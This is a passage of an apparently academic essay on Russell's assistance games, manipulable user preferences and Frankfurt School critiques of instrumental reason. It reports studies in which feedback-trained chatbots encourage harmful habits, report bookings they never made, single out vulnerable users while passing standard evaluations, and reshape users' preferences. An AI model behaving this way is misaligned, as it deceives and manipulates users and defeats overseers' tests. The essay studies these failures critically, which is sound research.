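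Spizzirri argues that methods of this kind only put off the problem. When the machine has to act, it must apply some hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person, and he thinks asking about every decision is impractical. But few decisions are as hard as choosing a career, and a machine could ask its owner about those while handling routine ones, such as buying groceries, itself. Wang adds that an arbitrary pick is acceptable for a choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, though it would be a poor way to decide the future of Sartre's student. Spizzirri's objection is stronger when there is no time to ask. A self-driving car would be dangerous if it left every hard trade-off between passengers and pedestrians to its driver. Wang also warns that replacing preferences with norms agreed by the people affected wouldn't remove hard choices, because norms can conflict too.

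Incomplete preferences might also be useful in the assistant itself. An assistant that adds up its scores across many instructions has an incentive to push its user towards giving easy ones. Building on Thornley's work, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should rank outcomes under the same instruction but treat outcomes under different instructions as incomparable, so that it gains nothing by steering the user. They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale, and that keeping the assistant uncertain about its utility function, as Russell proposes, may also avoid such incentives.

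Wang's example of liver transplants shows how people can use numbers to inform a hard choice and still make it themselves. Sharing donated livers across the whole country gives the sickest patients a better chance, but the organs spend longer in transit. Researchers used historical US records to simulate hundreds of allocation rules, some of which ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. They compared the rules on deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, discarded any rule that another beat on some measures and matched on the others, and left policymakers to choose from the rest. Once the policymakers set the penalty, the computer automatically weighs urgency against distance for every patient on the list.

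## Where do preferences come from, and what if the machine changes them?

The woman choosing between law and music already had her ambitions when she consulted the machine, which only had to represent them faithfully. But her school may have shaped those ambitions by steering girls away from music, or an app may have done so by showing her videos about lawyers' salaries for a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that machines should respond to human values and needs "whatever they are". That phrase is open to the charge that instrumental reason takes existing wants as given.

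### True and false needs

Herbert Marcuse gave this charge its best-known form in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He called needs false if "particular social interests" impose them on people to keep them down, and if they perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He included most needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Suppose a man works overtime to replace his car every two years. He enjoys the cars, but the loan repayments tie him to a job he hates. Marcuse would call his need for new cars false even though his pleasure in them is real. He thought only the needs for food, clothing and housing, at the standard a society can attain, had an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

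A need can come from society without being false. Marcuse accepted that society has always shaped human needs beyond the biological minimum, so a love of chess owes as much to upbringing as a craving for new cars does. To judge whether a need was false, he asked whose interests the shaping served and what the need did to the person who had it.

The standard objection is that somebody then has to decide which needs are false. In a short 1970 book on Marcuse, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had acquired the right to tell other people what they truly need, and how he had escaped the indoctrination that supposedly affects everyone else.

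Marcuse had anticipated the question. He answered that individuals must decide for themselves in the end, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer", and that no tribunal could justly decide for them. On this view, people's answers don't count until they are free, and nobody else may settle the matter in the meantime. Marcuse admitted that he did not know how people under such domination could create the conditions of their own freedom. A year later, in the essay *Repressive Tolerance*, he proposed withdrawing tolerance from movements that promote aggression and discrimination, which suggested to critics that he was willing to decide for others after all.

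His answer does support the modest conclusion that a company can't cite its customers' satisfaction as proof that it served them well if it has shaped what they want.

### Wants that adapt to circumstances

Later writers found cases that don't require a theory of capitalism. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster started from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when they adjust, without the person noticing, to what she can get. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did, and from learning. Adaptive preferences, unlike learned ones, tend to reverse when the person's options change back.

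Amartya Sen, the economist who wrote about rational fools, applied the idea to poverty. People who can't hope for much often stop wanting it, because constant disappointment is hard to live with. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, though the widows were more deprived. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) repeats Sen's warning for AI developers who treat preferences as a measure of welfare.

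Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described Indian women who had regarded a husband's violence as part of a woman's lot, or who did not complain about earning less than men for heavier work. She answered the question of who decides more definitely than Marcuse did. She listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that governments should secure for everyone regardless of what people currently say they want. People may then use these capabilities as they choose, so someone may fast, provided that she could have eaten. Nussbaum, a philosopher, drafted the list herself but presented it as open to revision.

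Adapting one's preferences to one's circumstances isn't always bad. If a runner with bad knees takes up swimming and comes to prefer it, nobody needs to correct that preference. Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences on roughly these lines in 2009, arguing that they can be worth pursuing if the person endorses them on reflection.

Suppose a household machine notices that a woman never applies for promotion. If she wants to be promoted but expects her employer to refuse, the machine can infer her preference by modelling her beliefs. If she has stopped wanting promotion because women in her office never get it, the machine will correctly infer that she doesn't want it, and will help her go on without it. Her choices match her preferences in this second case, so the methods for modelling human error don't apply.

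Russell has a partial reply, since an uncertain machine in an assistance game will widen a person's options. If the machine got her employer to consider women fairly, she might start wanting the job again, as Elster's test predicts. But the machine does this because it is uncertain what she wants, and it loses that reason once twenty years of observation lead it to conclude that she is content.

### Making users easier to predict

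So far we have assumed that people's preferences exist before the machine arrives, but a machine can also shape them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes social media algorithms that learn to make users' clicks easier to predict. He suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so such an algorithm learns to push users towards extremes. Nobody at the company has to intend this, because the user's mind is part of the algorithm's environment, and the algorithm learns to change it in whatever ways increase its reward.

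*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes the incentive more generally, as an incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. It proposes that designers estimate these shifts before releasing a system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that the incentive depends on how much power the system has to influence people. A system that can influence people easily will often gain by trying to change them, while one that barely affects them gains little.

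The evidence for Russell's specific claim about extremism is weaker than his argument for it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, in which changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed, though the effect on each person was tiny. It also cites a randomized study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarized and reported greater well-being. Neither study isolates the effect of an algorithm that learned to make people predictable. Russell's mechanism also requires an algorithm that plans ahead, and most recommender systems in the early 2020s optimized only for the next click.

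People may also adopt preferences that a machine wrongly attributes to them. Franklin (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' recorded answers, and many participants then changed their views to match the false record. A machine that acts on a mistaken model of its user could therefore change the user's preferences to match the model.

Adorno and Horkheimer saw a similar circle in the culture industry. A single recommender system can complete that circle by influencing a user's taste and then counting the resulting clicks as evidence of what the user wanted. This comparison is a reconstruction, but it requires little adjustment to either side.

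### Which version of the person counts?

The robot's only objective in an assistance game is to satisfy the person's preferences, and it gets no reward for clicks. This works in the basic game because θ, the description of what she wants, never changes. If θ can change, the instruction to maximize her reward becomes ambiguous.

Suppose Harriet wants to learn the piano. A machine can find her a teacher and keep her practising, but she is busy and not very musical, so this would satisfy her wants at a level of 0.6 out of 1. Or it can gradually turn her into someone who is happy listening to playlists. The new Harriet would rate her life at 0.9, though the present Harriet would rate it at 0.2.

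| | Judged by her present wants | Judged by the wants she would end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the piano | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reshape her | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Let *w* be the weight the machine gives to the wants she would end up with. The score for reshaping her is 0.2 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.2 + 0.7*w*, which is more than 0.6 if *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

Uncertainty about her preferences doesn't help to set *w*. The 0.6 might be the average of two equally likely values for the piano, 0.4 and 0.8. A machine that judges by her final preferences will still reshape her even if it learns that the true value is 0.8. Asking her about *w* doesn't settle it either, since she would object today and approve afterwards. The off-switch doesn't settle it for a different reason. In the hotel example, the machine deferred to Harriet because her refusal was evidence that the booking was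 bad for her. If the machine counts only her final preferences, her refusal today is evidence about preferences that it plans to replace.

Russell can reply that preferences cover whole futures, so Harriet's present preferences already include a dislike of being turned into someone else. That amounts to setting *w* at 0, which would protect her from the playlists but also bind her at sixty to what she wanted at twenty. In *Human Compatible* he makes the more flexible proposal that machines learn people's preferences about the *processes* that change their preferences. Harriet might welcome changes that come from travel or argument and reject changes that come from an app studying her weaknesses. This proposal comes closest to Marcuse and Elster, who also judged wants partly by how people acquired them. But a machine could also influence her views about which processes are acceptable.

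### Eight objectives and their flaws

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), another paper Russell co-wrote, gives the most thorough treatment. It extends the standard model of decision-making so that each action can change the person's state of mind, θ, as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any action, including those taken while the person is in a different state of mind. In this model, θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate them.

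Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he scores doing nothing at 10 and the conspiracy theories at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a believer, and then scores them at 100. A system that maximizes the total of his scores, each given by Bob as he is at the time, compares:

- Two steps: doing nothing gives 10 + 10 = 20, and conspiracy theories give −100 + 100 = 0.
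- Three steps: doing nothing gives 30, and conspiracy theories give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

So a system that plans three steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and his colleagues prove a more general result for a class of problems with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. In these problems, a system that maximizes these moment-by-moment scores will always change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the change eventually raises the average score.

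Making the system short-sighted removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
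| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the machine | Gives up on helping her develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the machine leaves her development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
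| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Permits clickbait and limits what the machine can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers select | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

An assistant that relies on a person's initial wants can keep pursuing them after the person has changed, even though this approach sounds safest. In one example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he finds that he hates it. If the assistant still follows his original wants, it will keep urging him on. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a version of this case in the 1980s.

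Current methods of training AI systems involve an unstated choice between these objectives. Recommender systems that learn over many steps resemble real-time reward. RLHF can resemble final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Even *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, in which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the person's preferences change from round to round, makes such a choice by scoring each round by the preference she has in that round.

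The most damaging result for a purely mathematical solution comes from a case in which Carroll and his colleagues give a different character, Diana, the same scores as Bob. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the system that converted Bob, yet any rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. The researchers accept that the model could include more information, such as whether the change relied on deception, but they doubt that designers could list everything relevant in advance.

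They conclude that the difficulty would remain even with full knowledge of what people prefer at every stage. This concedes a good deal to the charge that instrumental reason takes wants as given, because uncertainty about preferences was supposed to separate Russell's machines from the standard model. They are still cautiously optimistic. Teachers and friends change people all the time without a theory of which changes are legitimate, and usually do so acceptably.

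### Training a chatbot on approval

The clearest experiment on the incentive to influence users is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation. In each round of training, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. The conversations covered 28 scenarios, with about 128,000 different openings, in four groups:

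- *Therapy.* Users who wanted to drink, gamble or steal liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- *Booking.* The booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to report bookings that it had not made.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
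- *Politics.* The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

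Attempts to prevent this worked poorly. Adding safety examples hardly reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it did improve the chatbot's test scores. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. One version could write out its reasoning privately, and there it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

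All the users were simulated, and the researchers built in some of the temptation. In the advice scenarios, for instance, users who did the harmful thing went on to enjoy it. Williams and his colleagues claim only that such behaviour can emerge, and do not estimate how often it would. They also prefer to say that the chatbot exploited flaws in the feedback rather than that it changed what users wanted. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the charge that machines manage people than for the charge about existing wants, though the advice scenarios come nearest to supporting both.

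An assistance game would remove a robot's incentive to lie about bookings, because a traveller without a ticket is worse off even if she enjoyed the conversation. It offers less protection to someone deciding whether to smoke. If she starts and comes to value smoking, a robot that counts her later preferences will treat the outcome as a success.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran draw on decades of psychology to argue that people partly construct their preferences by acting, by using tools and even by answering questions. A machine that asks what someone wants is already influencing her. They therefore think designers should stop trying to avoid influence and should govern it instead. They would still have the machine pursue a person's well-being, but within five limits:

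1. It should not set her short-term wants against her goals, identity and values beyond a fixed tolerance.
2. She should not regret the outcome too much when she looks back on it.
3. It should not shift her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
4. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

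The third limit has the most developed mathematics. Let *g*ₜ be the distance at time *t* between her expected preferences with the machine and her expected preferences under some baseline. The rule requires

Σₜ *g*ₜ ≤ *B* and *g*ₜ ≤ δ for every *t*,

where *B* is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap at any one time. Suppose someone's interest in long articles would stay at 0.8 without a news app, but the app lowers it to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and then 0.4 over four weeks. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1. With a budget of 0.5, the app would break the rule in the third week.

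Because the formula compares averages, it would measure no influence from an app that was equally likely to push a political moderate to the far left or the far right, since her expected position would stay the same. Regulators would need a measure that compares the whole range of outcomes. The second limit has the same weakness as final reward, because a person whom the machine has reshaped may look back without regret. It therefore depends on the other limits to prevent the reshaping.

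Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and leave the baseline, the budget and the tolerances open. They also admit that a baseline of non-intervention is wrong where a person's preferences come from addiction or discrimination. An assistant forbidden to change the woman's low expectations at work would protect the adaptation that Sen and Nussbaum criticized. If it is allowed to change them, somebody has to say in which direction, which raises MacIntyre's question to Marcuse again.

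### Adding up many people's preferences

Most machines affect more than one person, and Russell says they should serve everyone's preferences. In an exchange that Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that a machine need not contain a single set of values, because it could learn billions of separate models, one for each person. A machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would follow local preferences when its action affected only one group and make trade-offs when it affected several.

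In *Human Compatible* he supports this with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and so do those of a machine acting for all of them. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the machine is too. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant:

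*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *b*.

To see why, suppose Ann and Ben share a robot for an evening. It can do Ann's chores, worth 10 to her and 0 to Ben, or Ben's, worth 0 to her and 10 to him, or it can divide its time, worth 5 to each. Tossing a coin to decide whose chores it does is also worth 5 to each on average. Ann and Ben each rank the coin toss and the divided evening equally, so the robot must rank them equally too. The value it assigns to the divided evening must therefore be halfway between the values it assigns to doing only Ann's chores and doing only Ben's. Applying the same reasoning to every possible gamble forces *W* to be a weighted sum.

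The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves out fairness. With equal weights, the robot is indifferent between tossing a coin and giving Ann the evening, although the coin gives Ben a chance. The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be, and, as with the orchard and the meadow, the result depends on the scale the designers choose for each person's utilities.

The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Russell, Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai later showed that if people disagree about the facts, a machine that all of them would accept at the outset gives more weight over time to those whose predictions come true. Each person accepts this arrangement because she expects her own predictions to be right. Someone who turns out to be badly misinformed gradually loses her say in what the machine does.

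Harsanyi himself excluded some preferences from the sum, including those based on sadism and envy. Most people would agree with him, but leaving out sadism means judging an end instead of taking it as given. Russell makes a similar judgement when he tells Gardels that a right to life outweighs a religious belief that requires killing.

People may also misreport what they want in order to get more of it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that impossibility theorems about voting apply to a robot that serves several people. They study a game in which people first show their preferences by choosing options for themselves. Anyone who pretends to like an option has to accept it during this stage, which reduces the incentive to lie.

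Treating the present and future Harriet as two people and adding up their utilities would not solve the robot's earlier problem, because the robot's action determines which future Harriet will exist, whereas Ann and Ben exist whatever it does.

### Alignment as a question of governance

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that questions like these can't be settled by engineering alone. He borrows the economists' model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager. A machine can fail its principals in three ways, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. Its objective may be a poor substitute for what they want, they may lack the information to check what it is doing, or it may serve some of them at the expense of others.

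LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the system learns from arrest records, which partly measure where the police have been. When it sends more officers back to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm its prediction. The residents are the most affected by the system and the least able to inspect or correct it.

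He places assistance games under the information problem, because they model a robot and a person who know different things. They are less useful for choosing which person the robot should assist. In the policing example, a robot that learned the police department's preferences perfectly could still fail the residents.

LaCroix argues that no machine could serve "the values of humanity", because once enough people are included there is almost nothing that all of them value. Russell could fairly object that his sum doesn't require agreement. But it does require weights, and whoever sets them decides how much each person matters. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a household robot that leaves its owner without dinner because people in Somalia need its help more. Hardly anyone would buy such a robot, so a company that sells robots will give extra weight to its customers.

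LaCroix wants institutions to make these decisions openly, through audits, liability rules, public consultation and a right to challenge a system's use. He argues that a fair procedure would not be enough, because people can agree on a procedure and still end up with a poor objective or a system that nobody can inspect. Powerful groups would also influence the procedure. Similarly, Li argues that disadvantaged communities may lack the time and organizations that consultation requires. LaCroix's case would be stronger if he showed how such institutions should handle adapted preferences, since the widows near Calcutta might have told a public consultation that they were in good health.

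A defender of Russell could accept all this and still say that it is not an objection to his proposal. Marcuse blamed an economic system for people's false needs, and LaCroix blames the distribution of power. No robot design could abolish advertising or give residents control over their police, so it is unreasonable to expect Russell to provide one that does.

The reply works for wants that people acquired before the machine arrived, and better institutions would not tell an engineer how to write the program. But the reply doesn't cover wants that the machine itself produces. The design matters a great deal for these, because a system that maximizes final reward has a reason to reshape people that a system with a cap on influence lacks. The division between machine and institution also fails at scale. Russell mentions that Facebook already keeps profiles of more than two billion people. A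 machine that used such profiles to guide people's daily choices would be one of the institutions that shape what people want.

Carroll and his colleagues suggest that if a system has no available action that every version of a person would accept, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. An assistance game can't settle that question because it starts with the robot already in place, so the people the robot will affect have to answer it beforehand.

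## Is learning what people want the same as reasoning about ends?

People deciding whether to build a robot have to argue about what it is for, though a robot in an assistance game takes no part in that argument. It can discover that Harriet wants to learn the piano, but it never considers whether doing so is worth her time. Horkheimer complained that modern people had stopped using reason to address such questions.

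A short conference paper by two philosophers, Wright and Sparks's *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023), comes closest in print to making this complaint about Russell, though it does not mention the Frankfurt School. They call the standard model "an extreme form of instrumentalism" and credit Russell with an important move away from it, since his machine has to work out what people's ends are. But people sometimes want things that aren't worth having, as Russell admits, and his machine would pursue those too. Wright and Sparks want machines that judge which ends are good by responding to normative reasons, meaning considerations that count in favour of doing or wanting something. For example, a neighbour's broken leg is a reason to carry her shopping whether or not anyone wants to.

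They are probably too generous to Russell. His robot's end is always to maximize the person's reward, and it works out what she wants as a means to that end, much as a courier looks up an address without asking whether the parcel is worth delivering. If that is right, Russell has retreated less than they think, which strengthens their case for going further.

Wright and Sparks also claim that a machine serving pointless ends "isn't really an intelligent machine", however well it serves them. Russell could accept their use of the word "intelligent" and still ask what their machine would do differently. Wright and Sparks don't explain how a machine would recognize a reason, or what it should do when its judgement conflicts with its owner's. They say only that they are not asking for autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense, which requires a kind of freedom that machines may never have.

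They also call the role of uncertainty in Russell's account "ad hoc", and promise that theirs will explain what kind of uncertainty a machine needs. They leave the explanation to a longer paper, but the idea may be that a machine that had learned everything about Harriet's preferences could still doubt whether they were good ones, and so would still have something to discuss with her. That would put off the problem of fully updated deference, but make it worse when it came. Russell's machine has to conclude that Harriet is mistaken about what she wants before it can overrule her, whereas this machine would only have to conclude that she is mistaken about what is worth wanting, which is a mistake people make more often.

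In *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, Tasioulas (2025) argues that AI scientists treat optimization as the core of rationality, so it is unsurprising that Russell favours an ethics in which the right act is whatever best fulfils people's preferences. Tasioulas may be right about the field, but Russell's theory could still be correct even if it came from a narrow training.

### Ebenezer's money

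Sparks and Wright (2023) give more detail in a companion paper, *Human-centered AI*, about how a machine should understand the people it helps. They start from Aristotle's line, quoted by Russell, that we deliberate about means and not about ends. On their reading, Aristotle meant that we deliberate to find the actions that make up an end, as well as to choose well among them. They compare this to a geometer drawing a square inside a circle, who can't use just any trick that produces the right shape, because every step has to be a proper construction. Similarly, an orator who wins over a crowd by lying has not found an efficient means to good persuasion, because he hasn't persuaded anyone well.

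They apply this to Ebenezer, who neglects his friends and every other interest to make money, and whose choices are consistent. An assistant built on the economists' model would check that he wasn't confused, then help him get richer. An Aristotelian assistant would take his real objective to be the right amount of money, handled in the right way, as part of a good life.

Most people would find it odd for a machine to tell Ebenezer that he really wants something he plainly doesn't. Sparks and Wright reply that interpreting what a person wants is a separate task from helping him get it. Ebenezer might have full authority over the first but not the second. The distinction also matters for whole societies. If everyone accepted slavery, including the slaves, it would still be wrong, and a machine that had learned everyone's preferences perfectly would help to run it.

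The paper also argues that recording two levels of preference would not fix the economists' model. Sherlock, an addict, keeps taking a drug although he judges that he should stop. A designer might record both that he wants the drug and that he wants not to want it. But if irrationality is only inconsistency, a machine could remove it either by helping him quit or by helping him stop minding that he wants the drug, and nothing in the model favours the first.

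Sparks and Wright claim only that designers should take parts of the Aristotelian model seriously, and they concede that nobody has the formal tools to build it. A machine based on that model would have to learn both what people choose and which ends are objectively good, and people's behaviour is much weaker evidence of which ends are good.

### Who judges the end?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers a man who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in a field, neglecting his health and relationships. Philosophers such as Kant and Derek Parfit would call this irrational, because the goal is worthless. Gabriel calls their conception of rationality "both contested and indeterminate". Followers of Hume deny that reason selects ends at all. Philosophers who think it does disagree about which ends it selects. Joseph Raz allowed a wide variety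 of worthwhile aims, while Kantians expect reason to converge on the moral law. An engineer trying to build a machine that responds to reasons would therefore not know whether it should interrupt the man's counting.

Gabriel argues that machines shouldn't just follow people's preferences, because what people choose doesn't establish what they ought to do. They could all be mistaken. Correcting their preferences for missing information and bad reasoning isn't enough, because a well-informed and logical person can still aim to hurt someone. Gabriel finds more agreement about well-being, which most accounts say includes health, shelter, education and friendship. But well-being isn't sufficient either, because stealing may be in someone's interest without being permissible. He concludes that designers should stop looking for the true moral theory and look for principles that people with different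 moral beliefs could accept as fair.

Fairness is also an end, so Gabriel still judges ends, though he has reduced the number of judgements that people need to share. Disagreement among philosophers shows that any views a machine expressed about how to live would have come from somebody, most likely the company that trained it, but it doesn't show that the man in the field is spending his life well.

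That makes it dangerous for the machine to act on those views. Sparks and Wright consider the reply that coercion might be acceptable if the machine really knew better, since people would agree with it if they were fully rational. They prefer to argue that only human beings can have human virtues, and that some knowledge of what is good comes only with having them. For example, it takes courage to know what to do in the face of fear. Their machine could therefore never ignore what people do and believe, even foolish people. They admit that this answers the worry about control better than the worry about paternalism, because Ebenezer may have a right to be wrong about his own good. Even on control the answer is shaky, because it makes people a source of evidence once more, and a machine may decide that it has enough evidence.

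A machine can also act on a judgement in more or less drastic ways. Declining to manage Ebenezer's investments leaves him free to manage them himself or hire someone, while freezing his account doesn't. Sparks and Wright suggest that a thinner standard, like John Stuart Mill's rule against harming others, might be enough to justify refusing help in the worst cases. But refusal is milder only while there are alternatives, so if everyone relied on the same assistant, its refusal would come close to a ban.

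So a machine that judges ends would avoid the first of the four charges, that it doesn't address ends, but it would be more open to the charge that it manages people.

### Leaving ends to people

In a more modest arrangement, people argue about ends and machines serve the result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay on using AI in public debate, gives an example that involves no advanced AI. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating donated kidneys took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and ignored medical urgency. Patients, doctors and others argued about it through many rounds of public consultation, and the 20-year process produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables. Medical practitioners and patient groups praised it.

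Horkheimer would have had little reason to object that the algorithm didn't examine its ends, because people had already examined them. A defender of Russell can argue that assistance games also leave this task to people. Nobody faults a calculator because it can't judge whether its owner's purchases are worthwhile. Likewise, if Harriet never asks whether the piano is worth her evenings, that is a fact about her, or about a society that gives her no occasion to ask, and not a flaw in the machine.

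This is a good defence when people can state the end completely before the machine starts work, but often they can't. Sparks and Wright point out that people want fulfilling relationships without being sure what these consist of. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to help her be a better friend. It could remind her of birthdays, or it could write the birthday messages for her. Writing them for her is more efficient if the messages are a means of keeping her friends happy, but it defeats the purpose if writing them herself is part of being a friend. By choosing between the two, the assistant settles part of what she meant by friendship. It could ask her, but she may have no answer until she has thought about it, and then she needs something more like a conversation than a single question.

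### What a "no" asks for

Neth's robot treated a "no" as evidence and booked the hotel anyway. In communicative action, a "no" rejects a speaker's claim, and the speaker must then give a reason for it or withdraw it.

If a robot tells Harriet to book a hotel because it is quiet, she can object on any of Habermas's three grounds:

- *Truth:* there is a nightclub next door.
- *Rightness:* the hotel's staff are on strike, and she would be wrong to cross their picket line.
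- *Sincerity:* the robot is recommending the hotel because its maker earns a commission.

A robot in an assistance game can use all three. A person's reasons are excellent evidence of what she wants. From her remark about the strike, for example, the robot might infer that she would refuse any hotel with a picket line, which it could not have learned from a bare "no".

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) emphasizes how far language improves on simpler signals and argues that robust alignment between two agents requires it. Children have human intelligence, their values may differ from their parents', and their parents only partly control them. Parents pass on their norms and goals largely by talking. Simple signals are enough to coordinate simple wants. With three buttons a person can send three messages, but words combine, so she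 can say "no risotto, unless my mother is coming, and then without mushrooms" to someone who has never heard that sentence. Language would have helped the owner who could tell her robot cook only "go ahead" or "shut down".

Children also share their parents' biology and household, so the comparison doesn't prove that language is responsible. LaCroix also offers a weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for alignment, which is hard to doubt. AssistanceZero isn't a counterexample to the stronger claim, because it helps to build a house from a fixed plan, and he thinks signals are enough for tasks that simple. Still, his argument is mostly about information. It supports adding language to an assistance game, as REVOIR does, but doesn't show that a talking machine would reason differently.

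One possible difference lies in how the machine chooses what to say. Suppose a robot thinks that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to Harriet and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −10. It can explain the plan fully, or it can give her a selection of true points that always wins her over. If she always rejects a bad plan after a full explanation, the choice depends on how often she also rejects a good one:

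- Selective explanation: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6
- Full explanation, if she never rejects a good plan: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- Full explanation, if the drawbacks scare her off a good plan 30 per cent of the time: 0.7 × 8 = 5.6

The robot is candid with Harriet in the second case and selective in the third. It becomes selective when she wrongly rejects a quarter of good plans. These figures are invented, but the structure is the same as in the off-switch game, where the robot respects her judgement as long as it is reliable enough. Like the doctor who picks the most frightening statistic, the robot chooses which reasons to give by their effect on her.

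A defender can answer that people choose their words for effect too, and that anyone with consistent preferences, including an honest person, counts as maximizing some utility function. That is correct, so the fact that a machine maximizes a utility function doesn't settle whether it is communicating with people or merely steering them. It is more useful to ask what could change the machine's course. An honest doctor may drop a treatment, or even a whole specialism, after a good argument against it. Harriet can change the robot's estimate of what she wants, but nothing she says can count against its goal of maximizing her reward. If she tells it that some of her wants are none of its business, it records a preference for privacy and weighs that against her other preferences.

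According to the forum essay *AI and the second person standpoint*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* that moral obligations are demands that people have the authority to make of one another. If a man is standing on someone's foot, she can tell him that it hurts, which gives him a reason to move if he cares about pain. She can also demand that he get off, and he ought to obey because it is her foot. An assistance game can represent the first kind of remark but not the second.

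It might be unwise to let a machine revise its objective without limit, though. A machine that would abandon its objective in response to a good argument might also abandon it in response to a clever bad one, so engineers have good reason to keep some things fixed.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, doubts that today's chatbots could pass Habermas's test. He argues that chatbots, though fluent, cannot back up their claims to truth, rightness and sincerity, because they have no experience of the world, no place among their users as equals, and no inner states to be sincere about. He therefore calls them "linguistic machines" rather than communicative agents. A system that could show which training sources lay behind a statement would partly answer this objection, since users could at least challenge the sources. Monti's claim about inner states is the least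 secure, because nobody has a reliable test for them. His claim about equality is stronger, because a chatbot may shape the words in which millions of people think about what they want, while none of them has a comparable influence on it.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues restate a version of Horkheimer's first charge in technical language when they object that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose instead that each AI system follow standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people affected. A general assistant would try to be a good assistant, a tutoring system would follow the norms of teaching, and no single system would serve the combined preferences of humanity.

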